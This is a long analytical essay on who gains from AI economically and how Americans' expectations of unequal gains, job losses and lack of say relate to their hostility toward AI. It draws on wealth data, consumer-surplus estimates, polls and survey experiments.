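The average household in the top 1 percent receives about 2,300 times as much as the average household in the bottom half. The gains are also uneven within the top 1 percent. The top 0.1 percent held $13.3 trillion of shares and funds in the same quarter, so those households would gain about $1.8 million each on average.

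Averages also hide how many people get nothing. Only 19 percent of families owned stocks directly in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000, according to a Fed survey reported in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026). If the whole market rose by a trillion dollars, or about 1.8 percent, a family with that holding would gain about $540.

The example leaves out workplace pension savings, such as 401(k) accounts, which the Fed counts separately. Middle-income families hold more of those, so their true gain is probably larger than the table shows. The example also leaves out foreign investors, who own many American shares, and counting them would shrink every row. AI companies that were private until recently have a much narrower set of owners than the market as a whole, so their gains are probably split more unequally than those in the example.

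Ensign and Lahart note that the bottom half's wealth has risen by a larger percentage than any other group's since the end of 2019. But they credit rising house prices and pandemic relief, which have little to do with AI. The bottom half's total wealth is still only about $4 trillion, while the top 0.1 percent gained about $10 trillion from stocks and funds alone over the same period.

### Pay inside the industry

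The most sought-after AI staff have done nearly as well as the owners, partly because companies pay them in shares. About 600 OpenAI employees sold stock worth $6.6 billion, an average of $11 million each, according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*. Meta offered a few top researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Workers further down the supply chain can also get a share if they have bargaining power. Samsung's employees in South Korea threatened to strike for a larger cut of the company's profits from AI chips. They reached a deal, and Samsung's share price then rose. But Samsung's workers have a union, and Axios points out that American workers are often at the mercy of their bosses.

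### Why the costs can come first

Diffusion is the spread of a technology and its benefits from the first users to the whole population. With AI, it goes roughly like this:

1. Investors buy shares in the companies they expect to profit.
2. Those companies build data centres, which need land, electricity and a lot of imported equipment.
3. People and firms start using the tools for tasks they already do.
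4. Firms reorganise their work around the tools, with new software, new training and different jobs.
5. Their competitors catch up, and competition lowers prices or improves quality, so customers gain.
6. Workers who lost their old tasks find new ones, and wages may rise with productivity.

Shareholders gain from AI before it has done much for anyone else. In research featured by the Atlanta Fed (2026), economists built a portfolio that bought companies with high exposure to generative AI and bet against companies with little. It earned an extra 0.4 percent a day in the two weeks of trading after ChatGPT's release, or about 4 percent in all. Shareholders could sell and spend that gain before most Americans had tried a chatbot, while any medicines that AI helps discover may be years away.

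The costs of steps 2 and 4 also come early. A data centre uses electricity from the day it opens, and if the local grid is short of power, nearby customers may pay more. A firm can decide in a single budget meeting to hire no junior staff next year because it expects AI to do their work. Reorganising the firm so that AI does that work well takes much longer.

Suppose a company with 200,000 customers replaces 20 call-centre workers, each earning $40,000 a year, with a chatbot that costs almost nothing. At first the company keeps the $800,000 a year as profit. A few years later, its rivals have done the same, and competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, which comes to $4 a year for each customer. Together the customers gain as much as the workers lost, but the two feel very different because the gain comes later and hardly anyone notices it.

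The number of people using AI is growing very fast. About 56 percent of American adults used generative AI in late 2025, up from 45 percent in August 2024, according to survey figures in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). The Richmond Fed notes that people have adopted it faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet at a comparable stage. It also cites a Stanford figure that 78 percent of businesses used AI in 2024, up from 55 percent the year before.

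But most of this use is shallow. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that AI supports between 1 and 7 percent of working hours. In their own survey of users, the median respondent said AI supported about 10 percent of their work, and only 12 percent said it supported more than half. A firm can count as an adopter if a few people in its marketing department use ChatGPT. According to SmarterX, an AI training company, Brynjolfsson has complained that most companies still use AI as a "glorified dictionary". He thinks a small group of power users is producing most of the productivity gains.

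The United States is well into step 3 above and has barely started step 4. That is consistent with Lambert's view that the benefits will take decades to reach everyone. However, his figure of fifty years is a guess from history, and people have adopted chatbots much faster than the machines he compares them with.

### Growth, productivity and jobs so far

Construction has added less to the economy than the size of the spending would suggest. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated in October 2025 that investment in computing equipment and software was only 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of the year but accounted for 92 percent of growth. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and that other industries would have grown enough to replace very roughly half of the contribution. He disagreed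 with the many people who took his figure to mean that the economy would have stood still without AI.

If the AI boom raises interest rates, people with no connection to AI pay more for a mortgage or a car loan, a cost that polls about data centres rarely pick up.

Furman more recently estimated, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 percent, or roughly $185 billion a year. Edwards (2026), in *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks*, reports a similar result from the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, which credited AI investment and stock wealth with a third of the economy's 2.2 percent growth over a year, or about 0.7 percentage points.

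Stock market gains reach other people through shareholders' spending. Bivens estimates that each extra dollar of stock wealth raises spending by around 2 cents a year. At that rate, the trillion dollars in the example above would lead to about $20 billion of extra spending a year, some of which becomes wages for builders, waiters and other workers. So a small part of the gain does reach people who own no shares.

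It is less clear whether AI has made the economy more productive. Trials in particular jobs have found that people work faster and better with it. US productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, according to SmarterX. In March 2026, Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised national figures were showing signs of AI gains, and that Furman now agreed. But by November, Furman was calling the signs "debatable and not large". Brynjolfsson has a bet with the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 to 2029, but he has not yet claimed victory, according to Geek Way's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*.

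Whether the gains go to a few depends on who gets the extra output, and national productivity figures don't show that. The evidence on jobs is a little more helpful. SmarterX reports Brynjolfsson's finding that entry-level hiring fell by 16 percent in sectors exposed to AI, while employment grew among workers who used AI to extend their skills. If that pattern holds, experienced workers share in the gains while people looking for their first job lose out. These job seekers are mostly young, and young adults are also the group whose opinion of AI has worsened most. But the fall in hiring may also have other causes, such as high interest rates or a correction after the pandemic hiring spree.

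### The case that users get most of the value

Economists who think the gains are widely shared have a good argument. New technologies usually make their inventors rich but benefit everyone else far more, because rivals copy the invention and prices fall. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the American economy between 1948 and 2001 kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the figure at around 3 percent. By either estimate, nearly all of the value went to other people, mainly consumers.

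GDP misses much of this value because it counts what people pay, and most people pay nothing for a chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore asked American AI users whether they would give up every AI tool for a month in exchange for money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From how many people accepted each amount, the economists could estimate how much users would need on average to go without AI for the month.

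In March 2026 the average was $124.50 a month. With about 115 million users, that makes

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year,

up from $116 billion in July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since put the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The value per user slipped slightly between March and July, so all of the latest growth came from new users.

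By comparison, a 2025 forecast put worldwide consumer revenue from these products at $14.2 billion for that year. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by the same team of $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024, against about $7 billion in US revenue. In both cases, users' estimated gains were more than ten times the companies' revenue.

The gains also differed little by income. Higher-income users valued AI only slightly more, and the researchers found no clear difference between graduates and others or between urban and rural users. Frequent users, however, valued it much more, by about $37 a month at the median. Avinash Collis, one of the researchers, also argues in a set of slides that digital goods reduce inequality in welfare between countries, because free products are worth more, relative to income, to people with little money.

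Users also seem to gain time, which GDP doesn't count either. Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* shows from households' browsing records that people who use ChatGPT finish online chores faster and seem to spend the time they save on leisure.

### How far the argument goes

Users benefit from AI very unequally. The median user would give it up for only $11.48 a month, about a tenth of the $124.50 mean. Twelve percent refused even $500. If we count those people at exactly $500, they account for $60 of the mean. So about one user in eight gets roughly half of the consumer surplus, while half of users get very little.

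This helps explain the poll results. A typical user gets about $138 a year of value from chatbots, which is pleasant but easy to overlook. The average household in the bottom half would receive a similar amount, $160, from a trillion-dollar rise in AI companies' value. A user in the top 1 percent might get the same $138 from the chatbot, plus $377,000 from the shares.

The estimates also have technical weaknesses. The questions were hypothetical, and the Stanford team recruits its respondents on Prolific, an opt-in panel whose members may like digital tools more than most people do. People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Other problems could make the estimates too low, since the researchers capped every answer at $500 and people may forget the AI inside other products, such as search engines.

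The comparison with revenue is weaker still. It sets users' gains in 2026 against a forecast of consumer spending in 2025, and it leaves out sales to businesses. It also leaves out the rise in company values, which accounts for most of the owners' gains. Anthropic's value after its first day of trading equals nearly ten years of the consumer surplus from all chatbots in the United States at the July 2026 rate. The two aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's value rests on customers all over the world and on profits many years ahead. Still, it is hard to conclude from these figures that the owners are getting only a small share of the gains.

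Nordhaus's figure doesn't settle the matter either, because it averages many different innovations over half a century. If AI companies keep 3 percent of the value they create, a company worth $1 trillion should bring about $32 trillion of benefits to everyone else. Those benefits may come, but if they don't, either investors are paying too much or AI companies will keep a far larger share than innovators usually do.

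The evidence is mixed on whether AI companies can keep prices high. The AI Now Institute points out that the leading companies have hardly changed in years, because few others can afford the computing power, and firms with few rivals can keep prices high. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that users valued ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about equally, and that people who used several tools valued AI no more than people who used one. If customers can easily switch between chatbots, companies will struggle to charge much more than their rivals.

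Even a perfect measure of consumer surplus would leave out people who lose from AI without using it. Neither the $183 billion estimate nor Nordhaus's average subtracts higher electricity bills, the loss of skills or the wages lost by the call-centre workers. The $183 billion estimate also leaves out what people will gain if AI makes medicines or other goods cheaper.

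## Does the expectation of unequal gains turn people against AI?

Most Americans expect the gains from AI to go mainly to other people, and those who expect this are much more negative about AI than those who don't. It is harder to tell whether the expectation turns people against AI or whether people who already dislike AI are more likely to expect unequal gains.

The expectation of unequal gains could matter whether or not it is accurate. An office worker who gets a few dollars' worth of help a month from a free chatbot can still believe that AI does nothing for people like her, and vote accordingly.

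### What people expect

In May 2026 The Economist and the polling firm YouGov asked 1,549 American adults how likely it was that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone. YouGov (2026) reports that 64 percent thought this slightly or very unlikely, 28 percent somewhat likely and 8 percent very likely. Neither sponsor has an obvious stake in the answer, though the respondents came from YouGov's opt-in panel. Because the question was about gains for everyone, a respondent who expected AI to make 95 percent of people better off could still have answered "unlikely."

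In June, Ipsos asked a probability sample of 1,533 people in or close to the workforce who would benefit from widespread use of AI at work. In the *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), 51 percent said only or mostly business owners and executives, 27 percent said owners and workers equally, 6 percent said mostly or only workers, and 14 percent said nobody.

The sponsor, Groundwork Collaborative, is a progressive policy group. One of its leaders thinks a public ownership stake in AI companies could be "part of a solution", according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026), so the 51 percent figure is useful to the group. I still think it is the best single figure on the subject, because of the sample and because Ipsos published the full wording. Its main flaw is that the answer options leave out customers, who may gain a lot.

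Blue Rose Research, which advises Democrats, recommends that they talk about AI in "bold, populist" terms. In December 2025 it asked 6,265 people about the economy without mentioning AI. Sixty-four percent chose the statement that things in America are rigged for the elite, and 26 percent the statement that they are mostly fair. In March 2026 it asked 2,716 people how far they trusted leaders in government and the tech industry who say AI will create productivity that benefits everyone. Fifty-six percent expressed distrust and 36 percent expressed trust. Because the question mentioned those leaders, the answers partly reflect what people think of them.

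In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, which has no policy to promote, 71 percent of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, and 5 percent thought it would lead to more. Most families get their share of economic growth through wages, so people who expect fewer jobs have reason to expect a smaller share, although losing jobs is not the same as sharing gains unequally.

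All these pollsters asked people directly about unequal gains or lost jobs. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) describes what voters said in their own words. Roughly one in five of those who answered brought up AI replacing workers, automating jobs or concentrating wealth among its owners. That was the most common theme by a wide margin, ahead of misinformation and the loss of human skills. But about four in five talked about something else, so many people who agree that the rich will gain most from AI don't bring it up unprompted.

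People answer more positively about AI when the question is worded more favorably. In a Milken Institute and Harris poll, discussed in a Fortune commentary (2026), 69 percent of workers said that AI can create more opportunity than it eliminates. A worker could agree with that and still believe that AI won't do so.

### Growth for someone else

People don't seem to judge AI by whether it will make the country richer. Just Capital, a nonprofit that promotes responsible business, polls the public every quarter. Its *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to have a positive effect on economic growth rose from 47 percent in autumn 2025 to 59 percent in summer 2026. But the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good also rose between 2025 and 2026, and Pew's measure of concern hardly changed.

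So people came to expect more growth without coming to like AI more. The gains claim predicts this if they think the growth will go to others. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, from the politics newsletter Free Systems, foresees voters complaining about being left out of a boom rather than about a weak economy.

I would not put too much weight on this, because it compares results from different pollsters. A February 2026 YouGov poll seems to contradict it, with 45 percent expecting AI to have a negative effect on the economy and 16 percent a positive one. Perhaps people take "economic growth" to mean total output and "the economy" to mean jobs and prices. If so, they expect output to rise without improving their own circumstances.

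### Support for sharing the money

Most Americans like the idea of sharing AI's profits. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that 65 percent of those surveyed said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth that AI companies generate, with support at 75 percent among Democrats and 62 percent among Republicans. The result suits Just Capital, which wants companies to believe that sharing will earn them public trust, but another poll found similar support. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026) describes a Verasight poll in which nearly seven in ten supported making AI firms transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Support was 64 percent among people who heard that Senator Bernie Sanders backed the idea.

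Polls differ on whether people want the money as cash. In Just Capital's survey, a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits was the first choice of nearly every group except the youngest, who preferred public ownership stakes, shares and retraining. When Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from AI job losses, 54 percent chose creating good jobs and 17 percent chose giving people money. These answers are compatible, because a dividend adds to a wage while income support replaces one. *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, by Ramamurti, describes a Blue Rose poll of 12,000 people who imagined robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Most wanted to share the profits broadly, but they preferred guaranteed jobs to a basic income and thought jobs give people dignity and purpose.

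None of this shows whether sharing the profits would make people less hostile to AI, since keen users of ChatGPT can want a dividend and people who loathe AI can want one as compensation. To link wanting a dividend to hostility, we need to know whether people who expect unequal gains are also more hostile to AI.

### How closely the two go together

They are, by a wide margin. In YouGov's May poll, 51 percent of Americans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society and 25 percent were optimistic. Among the 64 percent who thought gains for everyone unlikely, 69 percent were pessimistic. YouGov doesn't give the figure for the other 36 percent, but we can work it out, because the two groups have to average to the national figure:

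0.64 × 69 + 0.36 × *p* = 51, so *p* ≈ 19.

About 19 percent of people who expect AI to benefit everyone are pessimistic about it, a gap of 50 points. The gap for worry about jobs is smaller, at 39 points. Among people very worried that AI will replace jobs they or their families depend on, 74 percent are pessimistic, compared with 35 percent of those not worried at all.

These figures give an upper limit on how much the expectation of unequal gains could add to pessimism about AI. If the expectation caused the whole 50-point gap, and everyone came to believe that AI would benefit everyone, pessimism would fall from 51 percent to 19 percent. If everyone instead stopped worrying about family jobs, pessimism would fall to 35 percent. If the expectation is only a by-product of disliking AI, changing it would not reduce pessimism.

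The true effect is probably well below the upper limit, because the two questions overlap so much. "Will AI create gains that benefit everyone?" is close to "Will AI turn out well?", so people who say no to one will tend to say no to the other. Questions about a specific thing, such as a family's jobs, overlap less with general opinion, which may be why the gap is smaller on those questions.

### Income, shares and exposed jobs

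If people dislike AI because they personally expect to miss out, those who expect to gain should dislike it least. Richer and better-educated workers do expect to gain more. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 46 percent of workers with a college degree think AI will improve their own job, compared with 19 percent of those with a high school education. Semafor reports a similar split by income, between four in ten of those earning $100,000 or more and 19 percent of those earning under $50,000.

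But when Ipsos asked the same workers about the whole economy, the gap disappeared. Two thirds expected AI to make the worker experience worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on people, and Groundwork found this view consistent across income, education, race and gender. Similarly, Quinnipiac found in the spring that richer people were much more excited about AI but no less concerned. High earners seem to expect AI to benefit them but hurt workers in general.

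Share ownership would be a better test than income, because shareholders get most of the financial gains. None of these pollsters reports whether shareholders like AI more than non-shareholders with the same income, though they could easily ask about share ownership.

In *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, analyzed a survey of more than 1,500 workers. Those who didn't use AI were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call it a threat to jobs. White-collar workers, whose tasks AI can do best, are also its heaviest users, so the workers most exposed to AI are often less worried about it.

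The exception is workers who rely on AI for some tasks but see at most minimal productivity gains from it. In the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, they were the most concerned about losing their jobs, while those who saw the largest gains were relatively optimistic. This fits the claim that the expectation of unequal gains turns people against AI, because workers' attitudes depend on whether they benefit from AI rather than on whether it affects their work. But people who already liked AI may have been more willing to credit it with making them productive.

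Age provides a test over time. The table compares changes in two of Pew's questions between 2024 and 2026, in percentage points.

| Age group | Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |

Across the four age groups, the more the expectation of job losses rose, the more concern about AI rose. With only four groups this could be coincidence, and the table doesn't show which change came first. Job expectations also can't fully explain concern about AI. People aged 50 to 64 are about as likely as the under-30s to expect fewer jobs (72 percent against 73), but 8 points less likely to be mainly concerned. This may be because some of the older group expect to retire before the jobs disappear, while many younger people are still looking for a first job.

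### Fear for oneself and fear for everyone else

The same split between self and society appears when pollsters ask about jobs.

| Pollster | About oneself or one's family | About other people |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 56% worry about losing a job in the family to AI in the next year | 77% worry that AI will eliminate industries faster than new ones appear |
| EIG | 24% see AI as a threat to their career | 42% see it as a threat to jobs in general |
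| Ipsos, June 2026 | 30% expect AI to replace or worsen their own job | 67% expect it to make work worse in the US economy |

The gaps in the table are 21, 18 and 37 points, but the 37-point Ipsos gap is misleading. A third of workers told Ipsos that AI wouldn't affect their own job, an answer that wasn't offered in the question about the economy. If we count only people who expected some effect, 47 percent expected their own job to get worse and 69 percent expected work in general to get worse, a gap of 22 points. With that adjustment, the gap is around 20 points in each survey. The Blue Rose gap may be a little too large, because its question about families covers only one year and its question about industries has no time limit.

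Many people do fear that AI could hurt them personally. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53 percent of respondents worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work, with similar shares across age, gender and education. But this fear can't explain all of the hostility, because about a third of the people in YouGov's poll who had no worries at all about their family's jobs were still pessimistic about AI.

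Someone concerned for others may pity the call-centre workers who lose their jobs or resent the executives who keep the savings. The claim that expected unequal gains turn people against AI covers both feelings, but they call for different remedies. If the workers found good new jobs and the executives still got richer, the pity would fade but the resentment would not. Polls almost never separate the two, since people with either feeling would agree that "AI will eliminate jobs and enrich owners".

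### Does the dislike come first?

Two answers in the Blue Rose survey of March 2026 suggest that people partly report their feelings about AI when pollsters ask them for forecasts. Fifty-six percent were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52 percent were concerned that this would happen for any reason. AI can't cause more job losses than all causes combined, so the answer about AI isn't purely a judgement about the family's jobs. Naming AI may have made job loss easier to imagine, or it may have given people who dislike AI a chance to say so.

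Beliefs about AI's gains also follow older beliefs about the economy. Blue Rose found that 88 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris thought America was rigged for the elite, compared with 67 percent of swing voters and 41 percent of Trump voters. YouGov found the same order on AI, with 48 percent of Democrats, 40 percent of independents and 31 percent of Republicans saying it was very unlikely that everyone would gain. Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* and found that beliefs about AI's winners and losers already lined up with party. According to *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan 2026), those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay job losses, while the optimists preferred to help workers adapt. The survey was taken at one point in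 time, so it can't show whether beliefs about AI's winners shaped people's politics or the other way round.

General pessimism also matters. In EIG's survey, workers were 18 to 26 points more likely to call AI a threat to jobs if they thought America no longer values hard work, thought good jobs were hard to find or were dissatisfied with their careers. These views are not about AI, but views like them accounted for 47 percent of the differences in worry that EIG's model could explain. Using AI accounted for 37 percent, and income, age, party and other characteristics for only 16 percent.

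Americans are selective in their doubts about AI, which tend to be about jobs, fairness and trust. More than half expect it to help economic growth, and more than half told Annenberg that they expect it to help medical research. So a commentator quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) can't be quite right that Americans answer questions about AI negatively because they have been negative about tech for years.

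Older distrust and the expectation of unequal gains may both explain opposition to AI, because the first can lead to the second. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans, judging by the last 20 years of technology, aren't convinced they will be among the winners. Someone who watched social media companies get rich while her town's newspaper closed has learned something about who gains from new technology. If she opposes AI because she expects the same again, the expectation of unequal gains is her reason, even though her distrust came first.

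### What the experiments tested

The experiment that comes closest to testing whether the expectation causes hostility is about a factory. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, recruited about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US in March 2022, before ChatGPT. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing a new computer-based technology, but the researchers varied the text at random:

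- One group read only about the costs, in the words of an employee who expected up to 150 people to lose their jobs.
- Another read that some jobs would go and others would appear, and that prices might fall.
- The rest saw tables with exact figures for jobs, wages and prices, which the researchers also varied at random.

They then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the company's decision was fair. The average was 3.23 for people who read only about costs, 3.68 for those who read a vague description of costs and benefits, and 3.37 for those who saw figures. So information about benefits makes people judge a company more kindly, especially when the description is vague enough for them to imagine the benefits for themselves.

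Prices had the largest effect on ratings. The average rating was 3.52 when the company's products became 50 percent cheaper and 3.19 when the price stayed the same. People also cared about jobs, and about pay cuts for the low-skilled workers who remained. Pay rises for high-skilled workers made no difference, although they averaged 38 percent in the tables. If people resented gains going to those who were already better off, larger rises should have made the decision seem less fair. In this experiment, people reacted to losses and to their own gains as customers, but hardly at all to other people's gains.

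However, the tables didn't mention profits or shareholders, so the experiment never tested resentment of owners. It also measured how fair people found one company's decision, not whether they disliked AI. A later study by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, comes closer because it asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians about generative AI. Again, people were at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs. If that holds outside surveys, the industry has a problem, because many people connect AI with their electricity bills and expect them to rise.

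Another experiment tested whether political messages about AI change what people want the government to do. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation, and a control group read none. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, about lost jobs and worse working conditions, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. All three statements raised support for redistribution by similar amounts, so hearing politicians talk about AI may be enough to increase that support.

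Survey answers can overstate how many people will act. In the same study, about 43 percent of respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, but about 3 percent did.

Two experiments made the threat to jobs more concrete. Battiston and colleagues cite Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of AI models doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos changed support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) gave information about AI to 2,000 managers in the US and the UK. Information about job displacement lowered their intention to adopt AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, enough to move a typical manager from the middle of the range to about the bottom third. Information about productivity had no effect on average.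 This is good evidence that expecting job losses makes some people less willing to use AI, though managers choosing tools for their teams aren't the general public.

### Videos that win votes

Blue Rose's video tests come closest to testing a promise to share AI's gains. Between January 2025 and March 2026, it tested more than a thousand social-media-style videos in survey experiments and measured how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos with a populist message about AI increased support more than videos on other topics.

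In one example, the speaker warns that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years and that corporations plan to keep all the profits. He then proposes that the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI pay for a plan that includes a guaranteed new job, protected income up to $250,000, free healthcare and secure housing. He ends by saying, "They work for the bots. We work for you."

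The tests measure votes for the speaker's party, which are a poor guide to viewers' opinions of AI. The video could win Democratic votes by reassuring people that they will share in the gains, which might make them like AI more, or by frightening them about AI, which would make them like it less. Because it combines a threat, a villain and a promise, even asking viewers about AI afterwards wouldn't show which of these had worked. To find out, the researchers would have to show some people the threat alone and others the threat with the promise.

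### The missing experiment

None of these experiments told people that a few owners would keep AI's profits, or that everyone would get a share, and then asked how they felt about AI. Vesely and Amaris's *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution* (2025) comes close, but it had 750 people choose between income distributions, which measures what people think is a fair split. The causal evidence on unequal gains therefore covers how fair people think automation is, what policies they want and how willing they are to adopt AI, but the evidence on hostility to AI itself is all correlational.

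A good version of the missing experiment would need a lot of people. Suppose that believing in shared gains makes 20 in every 100 people drop their hostility, which would be a large effect. Most people distrust such promises, as Blue Rose found, so a short text might convince only one reader in five. The groups would then differ by 4 points, and researchers would need about 2,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), a trial that Cornell University approved in June 2026, is designed for 250 people in each main group. With groups of that size, researchers asking a yes-or-no question would miss a difference of less than about 9 points more often than not.

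A small or null result would therefore be hard to interpret, because it could mean that shared gains don't matter or that nobody believed the text. Real payments would avoid this problem. If a state began paying residents a dividend from a tax on data centres, researchers could survey the same people before and after the first cheque and compare them with people across the state line who got nothing.

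## How much of the anger is about having no say?

A dividend from a tax on data centres would give residents money but no say in whether to have the data centres. If the power claim is right, many of them would accept the money and still be angry that nobody had asked them.

Psychologists have studied this kind of grievance since the 1970s, under the name procedural fairness. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker had people settle staged disputes under different rules. Participants thought a procedure fairer when they could present their own case, even if they lost. Tom Tyler later interviewed residents of Chicago about their dealings with the police and the courts, and found that their respect for the authorities depended more on feeling fairly treated than on getting what they wanted.

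An experiment that Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990 resembles a public hearing. Students worked on a task, and some gave their opinion before the experimenter set their target. Others gave it only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and the rest never had the chance. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. So people seem to value being heard for its own sake, and even a consultation that can't change anything may calm some of them.

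Giving people a say can also backfire. Robert Folger and colleagues found that people who had a voice sometimes resented an unfair result more than people who had none, particularly after learning that others thought it unfair too. A crowded meeting about a data centre that the council has already approved could easily have this effect.

These studies were about courts, pay and small tasks. The closest research on AI is about trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies in which perceived fairness and user control were among the main factors that raised trust in AI. But trusting a system is not the same as having had a say in its use, since a bank's loan-scoring program can treat every applicant fairly even if no customer ever agreed to it.

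### AI that people didn't ask for

Krugman thinks people dislike AI partly because employers and software companies force it on them. It is easy to show that people come across AI without looking for it, but much harder to show that this is why they dislike it.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 60 percent of adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, while 49 percent use chatbots. At least 11 percent therefore read AI summaries without using a chatbot. Another 10 percent weren't sure whether they had read one, so some people probably use AI without noticing. Many of these readers may find the summaries useful.

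Among employed adults, 38 percent use chatbots for tasks at work, a figure that includes both people who chose the tool and people whose managers told them to use it. Suppose two bookkeepers each save an hour a week with the same program, but one found it herself while the other's manager requires it and counts how often he opens it. If he is more hostile to AI, the lack of choice is a better explanation than the lack of gains, since both save the same amount of time. A pollster could make this comparison by asking workers how much time AI saves them and whether they could refuse to use it.

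Some indirect evidence suggests that choice matters. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people trust a technology more when they are free to choose whether to use it. People also feel little control over their data. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 71 percent expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3 percent expected it to become more secure.

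### Whom people trust to decide

People often don't mind having no say if they trust whoever decides. Few airline passengers want a vote on how to fly the plane. But most Americans don't trust either the companies that build AI or the government that is supposed to regulate them. The table gives the percentage of adults who told Pew they had little or no confidence in each.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
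|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

In 2026, 59 percent of adults lacked confidence in one and 67 percent in the other, so at least 26 percent lacked confidence in both. In their view, nobody with power over AI is acting on their behalf.

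Confidence in the government depends heavily on who runs it. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden between the two surveys, and doubt about regulation fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats. Democrats who lost confidence may be angrier at Trump than at having no say over AI. Doubt about companies changed less, and the changes in the two parties offset each other.

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But AI can be under human control without the public having any more say over it, for example if a company's directors can switch off its models at any time.

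Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who answered the poll, had both kinds of control in mind. He mentioned the killer robots of *The Terminator*, and he expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job. He also said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Voting may not seem to offer much control either, because few respondents thought one party would handle AI better than the other.

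### Distrust compared with fear

Surveys that ask about trust, fear and other attitudes together give an idea of how much distrust matters. Researchers analyse the answers with regression, which estimates how closely each factor is related to an opinion when the others stay the same.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to predict support for slowing AI development and for banning its most advanced forms. The results are in standard deviations, so a figure of 0.5 means that people one standard deviation above average on a factor (about the top sixth) tend to be half a standard deviation above average in their support. The researchers ran the analysis first without people's sense of how dangerous AI is and then with it.

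| Factor | Slowing AI, danger left out | Slowing AI, danger included | Banning advanced AI, danger left out | Banning advanced AI, danger included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
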